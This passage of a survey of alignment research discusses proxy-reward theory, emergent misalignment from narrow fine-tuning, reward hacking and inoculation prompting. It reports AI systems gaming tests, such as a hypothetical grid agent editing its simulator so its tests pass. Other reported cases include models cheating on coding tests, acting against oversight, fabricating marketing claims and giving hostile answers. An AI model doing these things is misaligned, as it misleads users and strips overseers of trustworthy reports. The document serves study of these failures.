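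These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. The proof for continuous states constructs a bad proxy by adding a thin spike to people's true values at the worst possible state. Cross and colleagues admit that this isn't a very natural thing for a system to learn, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate how likely a bad proxy is, they would need to know which goals training tends to produce, and forecasters disagree widely about that.

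### Rewarding the steps toward a goal

Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may hate them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell the difference will cook more vegetables even for the person who hates them, when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight confusion of means with ends can dominate a system's behaviour.

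The model is a world with three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. On each step there, it can try to move to an intermediate state, and it succeeds with a small probability ε. The intermediate state has a reward of −1. From there, the system can stay for any number of steps or go to the goal, which has a large reward M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state. People want the highest average reward per step.

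For example, let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. One trip to the goal and back takes about 102 steps, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99, an average of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the system's learned reward for the intermediate state is 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. A full trip then appears to earn 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 5 per step. The system therefore stays there and never reaches the goal. By people's real standards it earns −1 per step, the worst average possible in this world. Even a learned reward of 1 would be just enough to cause this.

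In the general result, the learned reward is a mixture, (1 − β)r + βV\*, up to a change of scale and a constant. Here r is the true reward, V\* is how promising each state is as a route to future rewards, and β is the degree of confusion. For any β above zero, a system that optimises this mixture gets stuck in the intermediate state if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Standard methods of learning a reward from people's choices can produce this confusion. They assume that a person comparing two short clips of behaviour adds up the rewards in each, but people also consider where each clip is heading. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps in this way, the reward learned from unlimited data is V\* plus a constant. In the three-state world with ε = 0.01, the system then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01.

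Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Researchers trained an agent on a reward learned from human feedback, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. A system that had learned to value these short successes might repeat the one-minute exercise for years, because a cured patient would stop coming and the successes would end. A widely deployed system like this would promote early signs of progress instead of the progress itself.

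A decent company would notice the therapist's behaviour and fix it, but the system might then settle on a different intermediate step. The problem also arises only when the goal is hard to revisit and some unrewarding but promising state is easy to repeat. The theorem covers only the three-state world, and its definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings.

Designers can also reward progress safely in some cases. Marklund and colleagues mention a 1999 method by Andrew Ng and two co-authors for adding rewards without changing which behaviour is best. In a simple version, the system gains a bonus when it reaches the intermediate state and loses it when it leaves, so waiting there earns nothing. But the designer has to know which part of the reward is the bonus, and a reward learned from people's choices doesn't have that part marked.

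### How much information a safe objective needs

In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) ask a broader question: how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system in a complex world before it was safe to let it optimise a fixed objective. They study objectives that score outcomes, regardless of how the system brought them about. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is to have few outages and to pass regular safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score is excellent, but a catastrophic blackout is now much more likely.

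Their result uses three definitions:

- The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average result a system can get if it acts without any information about the world or about what the designer wants. An untrained robot just falls over and lies there, so this is roughly the value of leaving things as they are.
- The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best average result when a very capable system knows the world well but optimises a goal that contains no information about what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where this is far worse than V₀, because the system rearranges the world for an arbitrary purpose.
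- The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which a system that knows the world could bring it about, averaged over the worlds that might turn out to be the real one.

They call a result catastrophic if it is below a threshold V†, which is somewhere between the primordial and contemporary values. If the system's average result is to reach that threshold, its objective must satisfy

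I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the number of bits of information that the system's objective r̂ contains about the true reward r\*. On the right, p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the result that defines the primordial value. D is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, defined as D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

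For example, if the threshold is 0.5, the baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million, then D is about 2.33 bits and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

A simplified case shows where the number comes from. There are a million possible worlds, each with its own set of attainable outcomes, of which 1% are safe. The designer has to fix the objective without knowing which world is real. If the objective contains no information about safety, the attainable outcome it ranks highest is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information for each world. Information about one world's outcomes doesn't help with another's, so the designer needs at least 2.33 million bits in total.

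This is about 290 kilobytes, which is not a prohibitive amount of information and is less than a typical phone photograph. The minimum is inversely proportional to attainability, so it becomes prohibitive if attainability is much lower. It is about 290 gigabytes at an attainability of one in a trillion, and about 290,000 terabytes at one in a billion billion. The baseline term matters much less, since making it a hundred times smaller raises the minimum only from 2.3 million to 5.6 million bits.

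Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures for the coding agent. They treat an outcome as a complete record of everything the agent will observe, and suggest that specifying one record could take terabytes and that the objective might need to cover millions or billions of them. But the formula depends on how hard it is to find any safe outcome, and that can be much easier than specifying a particular one. D would be as large as a terabyte only if almost no outcomes were safe, with a baseline term of around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. This could be true if outcomes are raw data, because a random terabyte is nearly certain to be noise. Much of the required information would then describe what a normal working world looks like, and a system could probably learn most of that by observation.

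The bound also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout was bad would give no reason to expect the next one to be bad. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes come in groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula then uses the attainability of a whole group rather than of a single outcome.

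They argue that this may not help much, because a group might be no more attainable than a single outcome. They consider an extreme case in which either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. That case seems wrong for a broad group such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt". Any exact sequence of events may be extremely unlikely, but a competent operator can nearly always bring about some member of the group. If the group's attainability is 0.9, the minimum falls to about 2.6 bits, which is no obstacle.

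The best reply is that people don't value every member of such a group equally. For a while, the grid agent that loosened the safety limits also kept the power on and hurt nobody. A strong optimiser is likely to search for these odd members. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the futures people would accept form broad groups that a system can still recognise when it is searching for extreme cases.

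### What a model has learned from text

None of these mathematical models directly represents what a language model knows about people's values from its training text. The system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model optimises only the attributes in its proxy, even if it knows about the others. In Marklund and colleagues' later model, knowledge from text could count toward the required information if it shaped the objective.

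A model might learn a lot of information about what people want. Suppose it reads a trillion words and learns ten bits from each, and only one bit in a million is about what people want. That would still be ten million bits, more than four times the minimum in the example above. The bound is only a minimum, so having enough bits wouldn't prove that the objective was safe.

The system's objective also has to reflect this knowledge. The grid agent might know that the engineers would be horrified, but that knowledge doesn't affect its score if developers train it only on outage counts and test results. It can affect the score if another language model grades the agent's work and reads the changes to the simulator, at least when the grader notices the problem.

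Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that today's development methods produce, including rewards learned from human feedback. They are right that a learned reward is also a fixed function that contains limited information. But the assumption of independence is least plausible for a reward built on a language model, which applies what it learned about one case to millions of similar ones. The models seem to fit best where developers train a system very hard on a narrow, measurable score.

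### How hard the system optimises

The worst results in these models appear when a system optimises as far as it can. Today's assistants don't go that far, because developers train them for a limited time, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original pretrained model, and then usually freeze them before release. An assistant that has picked up a habit of flattery, for example, doesn't search all possible sentences for the most flattering one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen system isn't explicitly optimising an objective, but leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

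Their paper and the one by Cross and colleagues use the same formula for partial optimisation. Suppose a system would choose option x with probability p(x) before optimising, and g(x) is how highly it values that option. After optimising, it chooses x with a probability proportional to p(x)e^(k·g(x)), where k is the strength of optimisation. At k = 0 the probabilities don't change, and as k grows the system chooses the option it values most increasingly often.

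An invented example has 1,000 equally likely options. People and the system both value 899 of them at 0.5 and another 100 at 0.9. The last is a disaster, which people value at 0 and the system values at 1.

| Strength of optimisation (k) | Average value to people | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.84 | 6.9% |
| 50 | 0.36 | 60% |
| 100 | below 0.01 | 99.5% |

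Moderate optimisation is much better for people than none, but strong optimisation is almost certain to end in disaster. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They proved that, however few bits the designer can supply, some objective within that limit gives a better average result than the contemporary value if it is optimised gently enough. The proof assumes that policies that look equally good without information are not all equally good.

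A company can't tell from the law where to stop. In the invented example, the average score by the system's own standards keeps rising as k increases, so a company that watched only that score would never see the peak. People's average is also slightly higher at k = 20 than at k = 10, though the chance of disaster has tripled. Stopping early also gives up some of the good a very capable system could do, so a company would be strongly tempted to keep going.

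Cross and colleagues suggest building systems that don't maximise, such as *quantilizers*, a design by Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer chooses at random from some top fraction of its options. With the top 10% in the example above, it would have a 1% chance of choosing the disaster and an average value of 0.89. With the top 0.1%, it would choose the disaster every time, so someone still has to choose a sensible fraction.

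Freezing each model before release doesn't remove all the optimisation pressure. A company that tests several versions every month and keeps the one users return to most is still optimising for return visits.

### Correcting the objective

In the recommender example, A + B was a good objective to begin with and became a bad one later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this with the *sensitivity* of an attribute, which is how much utility people gain for each unit of resources spent on it:

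sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

For the recommender, the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). It starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the system should first work on revenue and engagement. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and after that point diversity and well-being are more urgent.

Their Theorem 3 turns this into a procedure. Suppose the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest current sensitivities and values them as people do, and the system never gives up an omitted attribute without getting as much as it can for the proxy in return. Then there is a region around the current state in which every gain in the proxy is also a gain for people. The designer can let the system run within that region, look at the result, choose a new proxy and repeat.

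The designer has to review the system often enough. Suppose A and B each rise by one point a week. Utility peaks after four weeks, is back where it started after six, and reaches its lowest point about half a day later. A review every four weeks would catch the system when utility peaks, while a review every eight weeks would come after the damage was complete. If the system worked ten times faster, utility would peak in under three days, and a review every four weeks would also be too late. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee therefore requires a limit on how far the system can change the world between reviews.

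This is a formal argument for oversight as repeated correction. The designer never has to write a complete objective, only one that is good enough until the next review. But the system must also be required not to waste resources. Without this requirement, the worst possible system might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to turn it off immediately.

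Another of their remedies is to forbid the system from changing any attribute outside its proxy. If the proxy matches people's utility on the attributes it includes, any increase in the proxy then makes people better off, but the system may be unable to increase it. In the recommender example, holding C and D at 7 leaves no spare resources, so A and B have to stay at 1.

Combining the two remedies works better. At each review, the designer gives the system only the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others fixed. It might first trade A against C, which leads to (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18. Then it trades B against D and reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this procedure always ends at the best state, provided returns never increase and the resource limit is similarly well behaved.

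Marklund and colleagues also recommend updating the objective as the system works. The designer could comment on the system's actions, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and use the world around it to learn what the designer wants. They leave the question of when this prevents a catastrophe to future work.

The conditions for these guarantees are hard to meet when a system has a billion users and hardly anyone checks its work. The designer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sees the whole state of the world at each review, including the community's well-being, which they describe as extremely challenging to measure. A company that measures only revenue and engagement would see both still rising at (7, 7, 1, 1) and would have no reason to change anything. The system also has to accept each new objective, and a system with long-range goals of its own would have an instrumental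 reason to resist the change.

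## Training experiments that change a model's values

Researchers can also study how training shapes a model's values by training copies of one model on different data, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how the copies behave. Any difference must come from the data or from chance, and training several copies on each dataset helps to rule out chance.

The early experiments used small networks in simple games. In one, a network trained to find cheese in a maze learned to head for the corner instead. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that a system keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. Reaching the corner and reaching the cheese had earned the same reward, so training couldn't favour one over the other. A language model's training is compatible with far more goals, because many different kinds of people could have written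 any given set of example answers.

### Insecure code

In the best-known experiment of this kind on a language model, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a Python program and the assistant replied with code containing a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention.

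The new model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, mentions praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour like this that appears after training on a narrow task.

Two comparison copies of the model help to explain the result. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the requests were changed to give a legitimate purpose for it, such as a class on computer security. Neither copy became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the second copy learned from the same insecure code, the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the assistant's answer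 makes sense without assuming that the assistant means harm.

To measure the effect, the researchers repeatedly asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for, and had another language model judge the answers. The rate of hostile answers depends heavily on the model and the training data. One later team got them 40% of the time from a model with only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). But *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and only one of them gave a significant share of misaligned answers, at 18%. The training data for all six included ordinary conversations, which seem to have suppressed the effect.

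The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and then tested eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, along with correct answers, absurdly wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. Copies trained on the correct answers stayed aligned, while those trained on either kind of wrong answer became misaligned, slightly more so when the answers were subtly wrong. A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted in much the same way, so the misalignment wasn't merely a loss of safety training.

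The hostile answers express an odd mix of values. After training on wrong advice about cars, one copy answered a request for quick ways to make money by proposing a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about controlling people or invading their privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Wang and colleagues counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, so an answer that only expressed a wish for more power would not have counted. The answers look more like an imitation of a villain than a plan. Some safeguards still worked. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave their misaligned models a standard set of openly harmful requests and saw no strong change. The hostility appeared mainly in answers to harmless questions.

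In all these cases, researchers deliberately chose bad data. Wang and colleagues also tried natural human mistakes, including insecure functions from public software and wrong answers to maths problems. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but those models had also become incoherent, as had models trained on good human data. Among the coherent models, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. These results suggest, at least for GPT-4o, that a company training on ordinary human errors shouldn't expect the model to develop Nazi sympathies.

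### A character learned from text

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o's internal activity for the cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into many features, each active on a particular kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then artificially strengthened each one in the original model to see its effect.

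The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", is normally active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature affects the model's behaviour. Several of the other top features respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of terrible advice.

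Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning strengthens whichever characters make the new examples more likely, and a character who hides security holes in other people's programs has other bad traits too. Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 999, and a malicious assistant is three times as likely as a careless one to write a given insecure answer. Seven such answers multiply the odds by 3⁷, or 2,187, which makes malice about 69% likely. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, a kind assistant would write it too, so the odds wouldn't change. The example shows why identical code could have different effects, although a network doesn't carry out this calculation.

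Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. The OpenAI team trained versions of o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The grader's scores contain much less information than written examples, yet several versions became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the bad character was already in the model and easy for training to find. Some of these versions mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

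*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates where such characters come from. The researchers found similar features in four open-weight models, which anyone can download, and strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the proposal by Marks and colleagues that a trained assistant is a character selected from human writing.

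Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and taught it to be safe on two subjects, harassment and illegal acts. It also became safer on other subjects, including ones they had deliberately removed from the training data. The wording of the principles behind the examples also mattered. A model that learned the same two subjects from consequentialist examples, which judge acts by their results, later agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty.

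The persona explanation fits some models better than others. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of one open-weight model on six kinds of bad data, then asked the copies about themselves. Some behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, as a consistent villain might. Others gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned AI systems. These copies may have learned a hypocritical character, or the fine-tuning may have changed some of their habits without changing how they described themselves.

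### When cheating spreads

A sensible company wouldn't fine-tune its assistant on sabotage, but companies do train models on programming tasks with automatic tests, which models sometimes pass by cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research examined how learning to cheat this way affects a model.

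The blogger thezvi quotes the study's abstract and the researchers' summary in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through invented documents or through hints in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had actually used. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it began to consider malicious goals and cooperate with malicious people. In this experiment and some of the later ones, models also acted against human oversight.

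Ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like conversations, only partly fixed the problem. The model behaved well in chat but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Removing the examples of cheating from the training data didn't help. Making cheating impossible, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable all helped. The last of these, *inoculation prompting*, works on the same principle as the request for insecure code in a security class. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer implies that it is the sort of assistant that defies its users.

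People drew opposite lessons from this. A member of OpenAI's red team, which attacks models to find their faults, saw it as a reason to think that alignment is solvable, because a simple change broke the connection between cheating and malice. Oliver Habryka replied that the need for such a trick is evidence that misalignment is hard to avoid. He also pointed out that a developer can't tell a model that cheating is fine on a task where the result matters. Both points seem right. Inoculation might prevent a model that cheats from becoming malicious, but users of a widely deployed assistant would still be relying on a model that cheats.

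OpenAI's earlier experiments gave a milder result. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on software tests. They also studied a model in the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time, and a comparison model that a stricter grader had kept from cheating. Neither cheating model gave a single misaligned answer on the main test, but both became more deceptive in other ways, such as being more likely to state an answer confidently when they lacked the tool needed to find it. So the value that spread was roughly a readiness to fake results, without hostility to people.

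The UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with public models and tools. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used two sizes of Olmo and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. When the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When only earlier training documents described the cheats, both Olmo models learned them but the GPT-OSS models didn't.

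The misalignment was much less consistent than the cheating. One of the worst runs, with the smaller Olmo model, averaged 12.8% across six tests. The model framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test but averaged only 2.4% on the other five. Another copy of the same model, trained with the same reinforcement learning but no opportunity to cheat, also drifted slightly toward misalignment, so cheating may not explain the whole score. In a variant that combined the documents with the hints, the larger GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned.

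Golechha and colleagues also found that documents about cheating could raise misalignment before any reinforcement learning, in two of the four models. Anthropic had seen no such effect. If the documents alone are sometimes enough to cause misalignment, the link between cheating and malice is harder to isolate. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Golechha and colleagues don't know the details of Anthropic's training and couldn't use its models. They suspect part of the difference comes from a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. With a high penalty, models more often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Perhaps a memorised trick changes a model's character less than a deliberate one.

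A model can also learn to think about its grader without turning hostile. According to OpenAI, training versions of several leading models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. A fitness-seeking model would show the same behavior.

### What models read about AI

If characters come from pretraining, developers might get better ones by changing the text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, which is far more expensive than fine-tuning. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model)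 or well (for the other). These documents made up about 1% of the total text.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation and gave it two options. The misaligned option always served an instrumental goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Some questions covered the same situations as the synthetic documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers had kept out of the documents.

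| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. A model that chose at random would score 50%. The model that read ordinary text was already close to that, and the stories of bad AI moved it to almost exactly 50%. These stories had no effect on the other situations. The table is good evidence that text can teach a model to expect good behaviour from an AI assistant, but weak evidence that stories of bad AI make models seek power. The drop from 45% to 31% when the researchers removed discussion of AI suggests that ordinary web text does some harm.

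Part of the improvement lasted after all four models went through the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned option only 9% of the time, against 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model pretrained on bad examples also did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that pretraining on many examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They also found that adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a company could try this without starting pretraining again.

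Adding examples of good AI systems to the ordinary web text didn't protect the models against later narrow fine-tuning on bad data. Under the persona explanation, the likely reason is that the villains were still in the text, so the models still learned how a villain talks. The good examples changed which character the models predicted an AI assistant would be, and a few thousand examples of sabotage could change that prediction again. The test also only offers a choice between two written options. It measures what a model predicts an assistant would do, and the model might behave differently on a long task.

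### Training on an audience's approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the case of the flattering assistant. The title comes from an essay that uses Moloch, an ancient god, as a name for competition that drives everyone to sacrifice what they value.

El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about the news. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o mini then played twenty people with different life stories, who chose the message they preferred. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the winning messages. In the other, it also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

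The table compares the model before and after training with the second method. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o judged that a message misrepresented the product or spread disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
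| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The deception was often small and specific. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product information didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The simulated customers saw only the messages, so they couldn't check either claim. In the political task, the models became more likely to present opponents as enemies of the people, and on social media they encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often. Training favoured appeal to the audience over accuracy when the two conflicted.

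El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With Llama, one method raised sales by 6.3 points and deception by 5.7%, while another raised sales by 5.9 points and deception by 14.0%. Their summary of the election result combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Only their summary of the social media result, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, describes a single trained model.

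The relative increases also make some tiny changes look large. The test set had 1,024 products, so at one pitch per product, Llama's 14.0% rise means about 27 deceptive pitches instead of 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. Harmful behaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, all except Llama's disinformation on social media, and that consistency is better evidence than most of the individual figures.

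Training seems able to increase deception without making a model much more successful. Under the simpler method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half while its sales hardly improved. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but a copy trained on randomly chosen pitches would be a useful third group. If its deception also rose, some of the increase would come from training a model on its own writing rather than from the audience's preferences.

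El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions. Participants chose the trained Llama's version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. El and Zou ran this comparison only for sales.

Despite these weaknesses, the experiment is closer than the insecure code experiment to how a widely used assistant might go wrong. The audience selected attractive messages, and some of them happened to be false. Users would complain about an assistant that praised Nazis, but few would notice an invented material in a product description. Small rates also matter at scale, since an extra 0.3% of a hundred million pitches is 300,000 deceptive pitches.

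### Undoing the change

A little good data can reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure programs and gave misaligned answers more than 10% of the time. Training it on 120 examples of secure code lowered the rate to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training it instead on 120 correct answers about health, a subject unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%. If fine-tuning worked by adding up evidence for and against malice, 120 good answers could hardly outweigh 6,000 bad ones. It seems to have switched the model to a different character without erasing the old one. On a wider set of tests, some of the bad behaviour was still above its original level when the retraining ended.

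Rao and colleagues urge caution about such quick recoveries. They trained one open-weight model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The model appeared to recover after about 40 good examples and to resist the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of bad advice could make the model misaligned again. Some of what looks like a change in values may therefore be a change in style, though this doesn't refute the OpenAI result, which used a different model and different data.

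A model can also seem to have recovered when it hasn't. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the researchers changed the road trip in a bored user's question to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. They call this *conditional misalignment*, in which the bad character appears only when the conversation resembles the bad training data in some way.

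Dubiński and colleagues found the same thing when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When they told the model to write its answers as Python code, the rate was 25%, and with only 20% insecure code it was still 22%. Adding good data had therefore hidden most of the misalignment without removing it.

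Training afterwards on 10,000 helpful conversations worked better. The rate with the Python format fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that format. This is low, but still too high for a company with a billion conversations a week.

The original comparison group had a similar fault. These models had learned insecure code from requests with a legitimate purpose, and they passed the original tests. But when Dubiński and colleagues phrased the test questions as preparation for a class, a newer model, GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o barely changed. This somewhat weakens the original conclusion, because a harmless reason for the bad code didn't fully prevent the bad character from forming.

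Inoculation had the same weakness. In one experiment, researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. The model behaved better on ordinary questions, but some harmless instructions, including one to be as truth-seeking as possible, brought the misalignment back. The same instructions did not cause misalignment in a model trained on secure code.

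Inoculation worked better when the model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. In a test with obviously false answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculating instruction led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written its own training examples, and 21.6% if another model had written them. Harmless variations of the instruction had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Training on written reasoning as well as answers also helped in some cases. Anthropic's training probably had both features, so inoculation may work better there than in these small experiments, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test Anthropic's models.

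Real training data usually mixes a few bad examples with many good ones, and this kind of mix is the most likely to produce a fault that depends on context. If a company added good examples to correct its flattering assistant, the assistant could stop flattering people in most contexts but still flatter them about their business plans, and general test questions would not reveal the problem.

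## Tests of what existing models prefer

Researchers can also ask a released model to choose between outcomes. A single answer is weak evidence of what the model prefers, because rephrasing the question might change it. Several groups have therefore collected thousands of choices from each model and looked for a pattern.

### From choices to a scale

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are events in the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty, and others happen to the model itself, such as receiving $500,000 or a kayak. The researchers gave a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only a letter as the answer. They asked each question ten times and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs,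 they tested only some of them, favouring pairs that the model seemed to value about equally.

They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, a statistical model from 1920s psychology. It gives each outcome a mean utility, μ, and a spread, σ, which is how much the valuation varies from one occasion to the next. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability.

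For example, suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and the $500,000 has a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The means differ by 0.6 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the fall in poverty with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73%. If both spreads were half as large, the probability would be about 88%.

Many combinations of means and spreads would give 73%, so a single pair of outcomes can't show whether the scale predicts choices accurately. Adding a third outcome allows a test. If the kayak has a mean of −0.5 and a spread of 0.6, the scale predicts that the model will choose the fall in poverty over the kayak 96% of the time, and the researchers can check this by giving the model that choice. They judged each fitted scale by how well it predicted choices they had not used to fit it.

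They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers the money to the kayak, the kayak to a horse, and the horse to the money. No scale can fit all three choices. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes.

### Coherence and size

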